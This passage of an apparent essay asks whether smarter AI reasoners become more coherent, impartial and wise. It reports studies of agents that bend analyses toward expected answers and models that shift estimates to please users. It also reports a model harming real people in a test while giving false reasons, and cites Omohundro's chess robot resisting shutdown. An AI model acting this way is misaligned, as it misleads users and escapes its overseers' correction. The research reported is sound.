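Reasoning made five of the six models more coherent. The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning scored 58.2 percent on coherence, while the largest without reasoning scored 41.3 percent. The medium-sized model was more coherent than the largest, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0 percent without reasoning.

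When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, almost all of them chose the better one more than 94 percent of the time. Their preferences became inconsistent only when they compared the versions with something else.

The test is very strict, because a series fails if it dips even slightly once. Most series rose overall, and a curve that never fell fitted them well. The test is also too easy in one way, because a model that always chose the alternative would score zero for all seven versions and pass. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but on average its choices changed little as the versions improved, so some of its apparent coherence may come from ignoring the improvements.

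Reasoning seemed to help least on contested subjects. With reasoning, the largest GPT-5.4 model's score rose from 56 to 90 percent on questions about life and species, but only from 7 to 10 percent on religion. This is roughly what we would expect if the persistence view were right. But the test included only four outcomes about life and species and one about religion, so a larger test may not show the same contrast.

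The two studies may be compatible. A model can rank 500 outcomes with hardly any circular preferences and still put an improved version of one of them in the wrong place. Mazeika and colleagues also compared models across a very wide range of ability, and coherence may rise quickly with ability at first and then depend more on how companies train their models. Among the more recent models that Ajayi and colleagues tested, size predicted coherence poorly, and reasoning predicted it better.

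### Identical data with different labels

An impartial reasoner applies the same standards to evidence no matter which conclusion the evidence supports. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested whether AI agents do this by giving them the same numbers under different labels. The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They could open files, write and run code, and choose their own methods.

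In the medical task, the agents received 20,000 invented health records and had to decide whether an exposure increased the risk of throat cancer. The exposure was alcohol in some runs, COVID-19 vaccination in others, and an unnamed "exposure X" in the rest. Yang had first measured each agent's priors by asking it which of two claims was more likely, 162 times per subject. All four agents rated alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely. These priors were sensible, because alcohol does cause throat cancer and there is no good evidence that the vaccines do.

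In the invented data, however, the exposure was harmful whatever it was called. In a correct analysis, which compared people who had been similar before the exposure in traits such as age and health, it multiplied the odds of cancer by about 1.8 or 1.9. The records also listed doctor visits and medicines from after the exposure, and an agent that adjusted for these would underestimate the harm. If an exposure makes people ill, they will see the doctor more often, so comparing only people with equal numbers of visits hides some of its effect.

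Yang ran similar tests on two other subjects, for a total of 1,800 runs:

- In the election task, someone had shifted the margin between two candidates by about 0.9 percentage points, and the agents had to say whether the shift was more than 0.5. The label was the United States, Venezuela or "country X".
- In the military task, the attacker had a 58 percent chance of decisive success, and the agents had to say whether it was more than 50 percent. The labels were China and Taiwan, Turkey and Cyprus, or two unnamed states.

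On every subject, the agents as a group answered yes most often when the label made yes seem likely beforehand. The differences were largest in the medical task. GLM-5.2 found harm in every run about alcohol but in only 12 percent of runs about vaccination, a gap of 88 percentage points. The gap was 84 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no answers did not depend on the label in the medical and military tasks but did somewhat in the election task.

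### Strong priors or motivated reasoning?

As in the studies of political bias, strong priors alone could explain why the agents drew different conclusions from the same data, so Yang looked at how they reached those conclusions. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the flawed analysis, which adjusted for later visits or medicines, in 66 percent of the vaccine runs but only 6 percent of the alcohol runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it.

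An agent might still have had a legitimate reason to think that later visits mattered in a study of vaccines but not in a study of alcohol. To check, Yang ran the medical task another 600 times with new data in which the exposure was harmless. The correct analysis now found no effect, and adjusting for later visits and medicines could create a false appearance of harm. An agent with a methodological reason for the adjustment should have kept using it in the vaccine study, whereas one looking for the answer it expected should have dropped it there and started using it in the alcohol study.

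The table shows how often each agent chose the flawed analysis.

| Agent | Harmful exposure, alcohol | Harmful exposure, vaccine | Harmless exposure, alcohol | Harmless exposure, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 percent | 66 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 percent | 8 percent | 12 percent | 0 percent |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 percent | 72 percent | 20 percent | 0 percent |
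| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |

GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash switched as a motivated reasoner would. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped using the flawed analysis for vaccines once it no longer helped, but did not start using it for alcohol.

The agents' effort followed a similar pattern. When the exposure was harmful, Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of 4.5 more commands after finding the correct analysis in the vaccine runs, compared with 1.1 in the alcohol runs. When the exposure was harmless, the figures were about 1.5 and 1.7. It seems to have kept looking only when the result was unexpected, as Kahan and colleagues suspected numerate partisans do.

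Yang calls this evidence of motivated reasoning "suggestive", which seems right. A surprising result, such as a vaccine appearing to cause cancer, is a good reason for an honest analyst to check further, but the checking should not end with a worse method. According to the file describing the data, the visits and medicines came from the follow-up period, so an agent had grounds to reject adjusting for them whatever the result.

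Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like a Bayesian with strong priors. It chose the flawed analysis in only 8 percent of the vaccine runs, yet it was 70 percentage points less likely to find harm from vaccines than from alcohol. In most runs, its priors must have affected how it interpreted the estimate more than how it calculated it.

It matters to the reader whether an AI agent applies its prior when choosing an analysis or when interpreting the result. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a drug is harmful, and the data are 50 times as likely if the drug is harmful as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, she should raise her estimate to 34 percent. If her AI agent reports the harmful result and adds that it has doubts, she can do this calculation herself. If the agent instead uses its doubts to choose an analysis that finds nothing, she won't learn that the data pointed towards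 harm, and she may become even more confident that the drug is safe.

An agent can also be impartial without being accurate. When the exposure was harmless, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly reported an effect in 26 percent of the vaccine runs, 40 percent of the exposure X runs and 32 percent of the alcohol runs. GLM-5.2 made this error in only 18 percent of the vaccine runs, where its priors helped because they happened to fit the data, but in 74 percent of the alcohol runs, where its priors didn't fit and made it much less accurate.

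### Clearer instructions

Yang also tested whether better instructions would help GLM-5.2. The first revision added a sentence explaining that the aim was to estimate the exposure's total effect. The second also made it clearer that the visits and medicines came after the exposure. The share of vaccine runs in which GLM-5.2 recognised the harm rose from 12 percent to 28 percent with the first revision and 46 percent with the second. For alcohol it stayed at 100 percent, so the gap narrowed from 88 points to 72 and then 54.

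A user can therefore reduce the bias by specifying the right method, so that the agent has less to decide. Someone who delegates an analysis because she doesn't know how to do it can't give those instructions. Even with them, more than half of the gap remained.

GPT-5.6 Sol's record shows that a capable agent need not behave like this. Its written reasoning suggests that it often applied a fixed rule whether or not the results fitted its priors. But Yang tested only one agent from each of four companies, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was more impartial because of its greater capability or because of differences in training.

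### When the user wants a particular answer

The agents in Yang's experiment had no instructions about which answer to reach. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, studied what happens when the user prefers a particular answer. They gave 14 models invented data on prices at 50 hospitals, some of which had merged. In these data, the mergers had raised prices by about 4.2 percent on average by the end of the period, but a simple, sound analysis of the whole period would find about 2 percent.

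Some prompts asked the model to determine the effect. Others began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger" or "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". A second dataset had the same structure but described shops instead of hospitals. Across both datasets, Allen and Peterson collected 2,160 responses.

The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt were often the ones that changed their estimates most when the user wanted to show no effect. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave such a user much lower estimates. These were among the best models when Allen and Peterson tested them, but their makers have since replaced them. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more sophisticated model can find more ways to analyse the data and is better at inferring what the user hopes to hear.

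Part of this trade-off may come from the measure used, which divided the change in a model's estimate by its original estimate. A drop from 2 percent to 0.5 percent therefore counted as a 75 percent shift. A weak model that had already found no effect could look impartial because its estimate didn't have to change when the user asked for no effect.

The prompt is also ambiguous, because it may be asking for advocacy. A client who tells a barrister "I want to show that I wasn't there" is asking for the best available case, not an impartial verdict. Allen and Peterson answer that a helpful assistant could present the findings kindly without changing the estimate. That standard is fair if the user, or anyone she shows the result to, will take the estimate as a neutral finding.

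If the result holds for newer models, it supports a version of the persistence view that the best studies of people did not support. More numerate Americans showed about as much political bias as less numerate ones, but the more accurate of these models were often easier to sway.

### How training can produce motivated reasoning

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) shows one way such a bias can arise. Howe and Carroll trained copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, by reinforcement learning, which rewards certain answers so that the model gives them more often. On questions that offered a choice between a smaller benefit now and a larger one later, they rewarded one copy for recommending the immediate benefit and another for recommending waiting. A third copy learned to recommend safe options, and a fourth learned to recommend risky ones.

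Howe and Carroll then gave each copy a written set of principles that favoured the opposite choice, and told it to work through them before answering. As training went on, the copies followed the principles less. They reinterpreted them to support the answer that training had rewarded, rather than openly rejecting them. In one case, the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose an immediate benefit, partly because "I may not even need it in a year".

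The copy trained to be cautious and the copy trained to take risks each found reasons to follow their training when their principles favoured the opposite choice. The direction of the bias therefore came from the training rather than the questions. Rewards depended on the final recommendation and the right format, not the quality of the argument, so the training did not encourage the model to reason fairly.

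Howe and Carroll used another AI model to rate how motivated the reasoning was, on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of the AI's. The instructions may have exaggerated the effect, because they asked the model being tested what it thought the right answer was before it considered the principles. With stricter instructions to follow the principles, the copies obeyed more often, but in most cases obedience still declined with training. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, on a model far weaker than today's, and they rewarded the unwanted answer every time. Companies are unlikely to do that on purpose, and nobody has shown how strong the effect would be if only a few of the rewards were mistaken.

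Still, the training in this experiment made the model better at producing rewarded answers and worse at drawing conclusions from the principles it was given, although people might expect the two abilities to improve together. A person who earns promotion by always defending the company's position might change in a similar way.

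## Can a reasoner find and remove its own flaws?

A reasoner can find and remove many of its own flaws, but it tends to miss the ones that also affect how it checks its work. To find those, it needs a check that doesn't share them. Mathematicians can now use computer programs to check their proofs, forecasters have to wait for events to test their predictions, and people deciding what is morally right have very little to check their judgments against.

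Self-repair matters to the convergence view because a mind that could correct itself would not need its makers to get everything right. A model like Howe and Carroll's, which learned in training to favour one answer, might detect that bias and remove it.

### Why an agent might repair itself

In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would want to improve its own reasoning. Whatever its goals are, better reasoning would help it achieve them from then on. It would have a particular reason to remove contradictions among its preferences, because other agents could exploit them to take its money.

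Thorstad's car buyer, who prefers car A to B, B to C and C to A, can be exploited in this way. Suppose she owns C, and a dealer will exchange any car for another for the difference in price plus a $10 fee.

| Exchange | Why she accepts | What she pays |
|---|---|---|
| C for B | B is safer | $810 |
| B for A | A is safer | $410 |
| A for C | C is much cheaper | She gets back $1,190 |

She now has C again and is $30 poorer, and the dealer can start over. Economists call this a money pump. If she first worked out that each safety star was worth $1,000 to her, she would refuse to give up three stars for $1,190, and the pump would stop.

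Omohundro points out that competitors and natural selection put pressure on an agent to fix only the flaws that someone is currently exploiting. An agent that could inspect itself could look for all its flaws in advance and remove any that would not take too many resources to fix. He expects such an agent to end up maximising expected utility.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes how a digital mind might find and remove its own flaws. It could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, change each one differently, test them for a long time and delete the failures. It could also rewrite its own rules of thumb. For example, when people estimate how much a company will grow in five years, they often answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. A digital mind might be able to remove that habit.

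Such repairs could achieve more than extra speed would. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

Sotala also suggests that an artificial mind might never have the human tendency to believe what is socially useful. The flattering chatbots described earlier make this less likely, since training on people's approval seems to produce a similar tendency. Most of these advantages also depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, but a mind that can edit its own motives could damage itself. Sotala imagines a person's digital copy who relieves her distress about dying friends by making herself believe that they are always alive. She may then no longer want to correct the belief.

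### Does avoiding exploitation make an agent rational?

The car buyer could also protect herself from the dealer by planning ahead, though her preferences would still contradict each other. Suppose she knows that he will offer these three exchanges in this order and leave as soon as she refuses one. She can see that if she accepts the second exchange, she will also accept the third and end up with C. Since she prefers B to C, she should stop after the first exchange, having paid $10 for a car she likes better.

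The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a more general objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety had often cited certain theorems as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing options that are worse by its own standards. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, is not about such choices, and it applies only to agents that can rank any two options.

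Suppose a woman can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it, but it doesn't. A trader might persuade her to exchange the egg for the album, and then to give back the album plus $1 for the same egg. Neither exchange goes against her preferences, but she ends up a dollar worse off.

She can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg, she would refuse to pay a dollar to get it back. Thornley shows that this rule never forces her to act against her preferences, as long as they aren't circular and she knows which trades are coming.

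This objection weakens Omohundro's prediction more than it weakens the convergence view. Philosophers already doubted that reason requires people to rank every pair of options, and the woman has no contradiction to repair. But Thornley adds that the most careful money-pump arguments for the other conditions assume that the agent can rank every pair of options. If that assumption fails, the threat of exploitation gives an agent less reason to meet those conditions too.

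A coherent reasoner can also have absurd goals and beliefs. Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Its preferences could be perfectly consistent, yet it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could then play no more chess. Doyle could likewise have been 99 percent sure that the Cottingley fairies were real and still been perfectly coherent.

### Checking one's own work

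An agent has to use its own reasoning to decide what in that reasoning needs correcting. Suppose 15 of every 100 conclusions in an analyst's reports are wrong. Ten are slips, such as misread figures, and five come from a false assumption that she also relies on when she checks her work. Each time she checks the reports, she catches 90 percent of the remaining slips and none of the errors from the assumption.

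| Checks completed | Slips left | Errors from the false assumption | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 percent | 5 percent | 15 percent |
| One | 1 percent | 5 percent | 6 percent |
| Two | 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 5.1 percent |
| Three | 0.01 percent | 5 percent | 5.01 percent |

Her total error stays above 5 percent no matter how often she checks her work or how many attempts she averages. She may also become overconfident, because each check finds only a tenth as many mistakes as the one before. After the third check, she might estimate that 0.01 percent of her conclusions are still wrong, when the true figure is about 5 percent. Because of the bias blind spot, she would probably suspect a colleague of relying on a false assumption before she suspected herself.

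Asking other people does not help a reasoner who judges their answers by the same flawed assumption. Arthur Conan Doyle consulted Kodak's experts about the Cottingley fairy photographs, then dismissed their doubts.

The 5 percent need not be permanent. A false assumption may lead to conclusions that contradict each other, and a more powerful reasoner is more likely to notice. But a contradiction shows only that at least one belief is wrong, and the reasoner must still decide which to give up.

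An AI system could instead use an automatic test to decide which changes to itself to accept. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no such test can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. They construct a new version of the agent that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test approves it and well if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong in both cases.

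That program is contrived, and a test can avoid approving any bad changes if it also rejects some good ones. A more practical worry is that a test can measure only part of what matters. Moser and colleagues also construct a series of changes that each raise the score on a limited test while lowering the agent's true performance. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a somewhat similar problem in coding agents that rewrite their own software. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, they report a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement.

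### Why an agent can't prove that its own reasoning is sound

A reasoner might try to prove that a change is safe instead of testing it. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. Suppose it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can show that the successor will act only on a proof of safety. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it must also assume that anything the successor can prove is true. If the two use the same axioms, the agent must assume that everything it could prove is true.

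The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that rules this out for any consistent system that can do basic arithmetic. To see why, let X be any claim, and let L be the sentence "If there is a proof of L, then X."

1. Suppose there is a proof of L. The agent could then prove both L and the fact that L has a proof, so it could prove X.
2. The agent assumes that whatever it can prove is true. It concludes that if there is a proof of L, then X.
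3. That conclusion is L itself, so the agent has now proved L.
4. There is therefore a proof of L, and X follows.

Since X could be any statement, including "this action is safe" or "1 = 2", an agent that trusted all its possible proofs could prove anything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. An agent can prove that a successor with weaker axioms is sound, but then each generation can prove less than the last. They found technical workarounds, though one workaround left the agent believing that standard set theory contradicts itself.

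Some researchers have responded by changing the logic. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver added a notion of what a system may assert, which lets a system affirm its own soundness in a certain sense. Weaver still found self-modification difficult, because the agent must approve every judgement its successor might make rather than just one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two others that avoid the problem.

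Others have given up on certainty. Abram Demski, who studies when agents can trust their successors, reports in *Seeking Collaborators* that he lost interest in the Löbian approach because results about probabilities seem strong enough. Logical inductors, for example, come to trust their own future prices within limits. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

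Although the obstacle rules out a guarantee of sound reasoning, a reasoner can still improve. People's judgement gets better when they learn statistics, even though they haven't first proved that their reasoning is sound. Such a proof would be weak evidence anyway, because a system with contradictory axioms can prove anything, including its own soundness.

### Proof checkers

Mathematicians can have a computer check their proofs. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the rules.

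In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used Lean, a program that verifies proofs, to check the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the roughly 15,000-page original proof. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof into Lean in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but the team also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy.

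The most substantial of these concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

The experts who relied on these arguments were able and well trained, and they had every reason to want the truth. They probably filled gaps in the proofs much as the authors had, whereas Lean doesn't accept a gap, however natural the missing step seems. The classification still turned out to be correct, so the experts had judged the result more accurately than the individual steps.

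A proof checker does not check whether the formal statement of a theorem matches the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a proof of a true statement slightly different from the intended one would pass. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in Axiom's theorem, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

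A checked proof can also differ from the written argument it came from. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result (*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, 2026). Checking the Lean version therefore does not show that every step of the written version is right.

Proof checkers can also have flaws. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and an independent checker both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of numbers. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, could not think of a case where a second checker had caught an error the first had missed. Lean's creator, De Moura (2026), was more hopeful in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explaining that the two checkers had different bugs and that the second checker's developers had already fixed theirs in a newer version.

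Lean now comes with a checker that Claude models wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's original kernel checked it (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The new checker's reliability therefore still depends on that assumption and on the original kernel. The developers also made a version in another programming language, so that a fault in one language's software would be unlikely to affect both. Mathematicians used the new checker to test an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

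### Slower feedback and almost none

Forecasters have to wait for events to get feedback, which takes much longer than checking a proof. Lean's new checker can go through a library of 2.5 million lines of mathematics in about 100 seconds. A forecaster whose 70 percent predictions come true only 65 percent of the time would need about 350 of them to distinguish that bias from bad luck, which would take nearly seven years at one a week. Her habits may also change in that time, and what she learns from elections may not apply to wars.

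People making ethical judgements can check whether their views are consistent, but not much else. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that question order, which is irrelevant, affected philosophers' ratings, but this finding can't show which rating was right.

Long-range policy is only a little easier. A government that raises the retirement age to protect pensions in 2080 will soon learn whether more people stay in work. The officials responsible won't be there to see the effect on pensions, and nobody will ever see what would have happened without the change.

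A reasoner that improves itself should therefore approach the ideal soonest in mathematics, later in forecasting, and last in ethics. Even if it improved rapidly in all three, it might have reliable evidence of its progress only in mathematics.

### Can debate or different reviewers replace a checker?

An opponent in a debate has a reason to look for flaws that an argument's author has overlooked. This helps most when people can recognise a good point once someone makes it, as small groups did with the four-card puzzle. It helps less when the judge shares the mistake. If both sides and the judge assume that a company's accounts are honest, even a long debate about its share price won't reveal any fraud. Skilled debaters may also learn to persuade the judge without being right.

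Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Ten reviewers who shared the analyst's false assumption would leave her error rate at about 5 percent. A single reviewer who had the same blind spot for only a fifth of those errors and caught 90 percent of the rest would cut the rate to 1.4 percent, missing 1 percentage point because of the blind spot and 0.4 by oversight.

AI systems from different companies may be too similar to catch each other's mistakes. All four agents in Yang's experiment considered vaccination the least likely cause of throat cancer, so a panel of them would have started with the same expectation. But GPT-5.6 Sol never used the flawed analysis that Claude Opus 4.8 often chose for vaccines, so it might have caught that mistake. Human institutions have a similar problem. Sotala notes that peer review can help organisations combat bias, but that working together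 can also produce groupthink.

It is sometimes easier to hide whatever might bias a reasoner than to remove the bias. An agent that sees a vaccine labeled only as "exposure X" can't judge it more leniently for being a vaccine. A judge can't forget who the parties are, but she can ask whether she would rule the same way if they changed places. Neither method requires anyone to know the right answer. But hiding the label also hides relevant evidence, such as what doctors already know about vaccines, and someone has to suspect a particular bias before they know what to hide.

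## Would more intelligent agents be wiser?

More intelligent agents would probably be wiser in some ways, because some bad aims depend on mistakes that better reasoning would expose. But an agent can also pursue a bad aim with very good reasoning, and people with high intelligence scores do only slightly better than others on tests of wisdom.

Aristotle argued in book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a person can be clever without being wise. He defined cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, which he considered praiseworthy if the goal is good and mere villainy if it is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but Aristotle thought it also requires being good, because people of bad character are mistaken about what to aim at. The barrister who spent ten years suing his sister was clever, and twice the memory for case law might have helped him win in five years.

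Aristotle did not think good intentions were enough either. He compared a person with a good nature but no understanding to a strong body that moves blindly and falls heavily. He also observed that young people can be excellent mathematicians but lack the experience needed for practical wisdom. Greater intelligence might therefore greatly help a kind person who keeps blundering but do little for the barrister.

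Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle thought practical wisdom chooses a person's ends, or takes them from her upbringing and works out what they require. If upbringing supplies them, extra reasoning power would come too late to help someone brought up badly.

### From intelligence to good ends

The hope that enhancement would bring wisdom can be written as an argument:

1. Cognitive enhancement makes an agent more intelligent.
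2. A more intelligent agent reasons better.
3. An agent that reasons better has a truer view of which ends are worth pursuing.
4. An agent with a truer view of which ends are worth pursuing will pursue them.
5. So cognitive enhancement makes an agent wiser.

The correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and rationality somewhat supports the claim that more intelligent agents reason better. But the tests behind that figure used problems about cards and bank tellers, which didn't require people to work out what to want. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether better reasoning improves an agent's judgment about its goals, and whether the agent would then act on that judgment.

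Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning tends to widen people's moral concern. Suppose farmers in a village are sharing out water in a drought. One who says "I should get more because I'm me" will convince nobody, so he has to give a reason his neighbours could accept, such as that his field is the driest. But a field in the next village may be drier still, and then he needs a reason for ignoring it. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it can't tell how far it will take them. The farmer could still refuse to follow the argument further by admitting that he only ever wanted the water. Singer's argument works best for people who want to be able to justify themselves to others, as most people do.

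Immanuel Kant made the stronger claim that acting wrongly is itself a failure of reason. A man who borrows money on a promise he means to break depends on other people's trust in promises. If everyone acted on his principle, that trust would disappear, so he can't consistently want everyone to act on it. The philosopher David Chalmers noted in a 2010 paper on superintelligence that, on a Kantian view, we might expect a more rational system to have better values. That expectation depends on the Kantian view being right, however. The borrower's plan is coherent by the standards of decision theory, because he wants money, expects other people to go on trusting promises, and gets what he wants by lying. A mind could therefore meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rationality without meeting Kant's.

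The British philosopher John Harris defends cognitive enhancement by arguing that much wrongdoing comes from false beliefs and bad reasoning, which education and cognitive enhancement can correct. A doctor who believes that black patients feel less pain will give them too little medication, and learning the facts may be enough to change what she does. Harris prefers this to moral enhancement, which would change people's motives directly, for example with a drug that made them more sympathetic. He worries that such a drug would take away the "freedom to fall", a phrase he borrows from John Milton. Harris is surely right about the doctor, but some people hold false beliefs about a group because they already dislike it, and they may be good at finding new beliefs to replace the ones they lose.

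Average scores on intelligence tests rose in much of the world during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Steven Pinker suggested in 2011 that this growth in abstract reasoning had helped people see others' points of view, and so helped to reduce violence. *On Why It Might Be Wise To Think More About Wisdom* (Torres, 2010) cites the psychologist Robert Sternberg's nearly opposite view that the world has become no more secure as scores have risen. Schooling, wealth and weapons also changed over the same period, so we can't tell from the trend what effect intelligence had by itself.

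### Clever minds with bad aims

David Hume denied that reasoning could reveal what to want. He argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that we can use reason to discover what is true and which means will work, but only a desire can move us to act. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Hume allowed that reason can undermine a desire that rests on a false belief. If the barrister is suing because he thinks his sister forged the will, proof that she didn't may end the lawsuit. But if he simply enjoys beating her in court, Hume would say that he has made no mistake that reasoning could correct.

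Nick Bostrom made a related claim about artificial minds, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing how to reach a goal. His best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. He allowed some exceptions, such as goals too complicated for a very simple mind to represent.

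Hutter's AIXI shows how intelligence and goals can vary independently. It calculates the best plan for collecting reward in the same way whether the reward comes from curing diseases or from making paperclips. Bostrom also argued that intelligence and goals could vary independently even if Hume was wrong about reason, because a machine could be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever else Kant thought a rational being must have.

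But the thesis is about what is possible, and we can infer little from it about what is likely. Intelligent people might be kinder than average even though a sadistic genius is possible. Someone who enhances her own mind starts with affections and loyalties, and a better memory is unlikely to make her stop loving her children. An artificial mind's goals depend much more on how its makers train it. When Howe and Carroll rewarded copies of the same model for opposite recommendations, each copy reinterpreted its principles to fit its training.

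An agent might also know what is good and do something else. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that during a security test in July 2026, the highly capable model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test, although no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated replays the model often took such actions even where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They also found that it often gave invalid reasons for thinking those people were simulated.

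Knowing better doesn't reliably change people's behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors about their moral views and habits. Sixty percent of those who specialised in ethics rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists and 45 percent of the non-philosophers said they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, a much smaller difference.

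Intelligence seems to improve people's behaviour when behaving well benefits them. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos sorted people into groups by their scores on a reasoning test and had them play a repeated game. In each round a player could gain by cheating their partner, but both did better in the long run if they kept cooperating. Cooperation started at similar levels in both kinds of group, then rose among the high scorers and fell among the low scorers. The high scorers may have been better at seeing where their interests lay, which Aristotle would have called cleverness, but their partners benefited too.

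### Could power grow faster than concern?

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement could be dangerous even if it made most people slightly better. They point out that it is much easier to do great harm than great good. Nearly anyone with a car could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but few of us get a chance to save as many. Cognitive enhancement would speed up scientific progress, which makes weapons more powerful and puts them within reach of smaller groups. Human sympathy, meanwhile, evolved for life in small groups and extends only weakly to strangers and future generations.

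Suppose one person in ten million would commit a mass killing if he could. In a world of eight billion people, that is 800 people. If one in 1,000 of them has the necessary skill, the expected number of people with both the wish and the skill is 0.8. Now suppose enhancement halves the number who want to do it, but gives the skill to one in 100. The expected number rises to 4, five times the original figure, even though people have become better on average. Enhancement would have to reduce the number of would-be killers by nine-tenths to keep the danger the same.

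These figures are invented, and they leave out defence. The same science that helps an attacker can also produce vaccines and better detection. Elizabeth Fenton replied to Persson and Savulescu in 2010 that their own remedy needs scientific progress too, because nobody yet knows how to improve people's motives safely. Her reply is strong if defences keep pace with weapons, but nobody can guarantee that they will.

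Persson and Savulescu would keep cognitive enhancement but want moral enhancement to accompany it. In reply to Harris, they argue that a person who finds cruelty unthinkable because of a drug would be no less free than one who finds it unthinkable by nature. However, such drugs hardly exist. Persson and Savulescu cited experiments in which a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting, but when Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the best-known of these with 677 people in 2020, they found no overall effect. Other research suggests that oxytocin's effects mainly benefit a person's own group. More trust wouldn't always be an improvement either, because it can make people easier to defraud.

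### What psychologists measure as wisdom

Psychologists test wisdom in two ways. One is a performance test, in which people talk or write about a difficult situation and raters score their answers. The Berlin test, which Paul Baltes and his colleagues developed, asks questions such as what one should consider and do if a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Raters look for knowledge of life, knowledge of how to deal with its problems, attention to the person's circumstances, tolerance of other people's values, and recognition of what one can't know. A quick "no, she's too young" scores badly, even if it's right. Igor Grossmann's test asks people to read about a conflict and predict how it will develop. Raters look for whether people considered each side's perspective, expected change, and admitted the limits of their knowledge.

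The other way is to give people a questionnaire about themselves. This has an obvious flaw, because a wise person will be aware of her limitations and a fool may not be.

*Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) combined the results of 16 articles and unpublished projects that measured both wisdom and intelligence. The table shows the correlations. The last column gives the typical wisdom score that each would imply for people with an IQ of 130, if both traits follow a bell curve.

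| Measure of wisdom | Correlation with intelligence | Typical wisdom score at IQ 130 |
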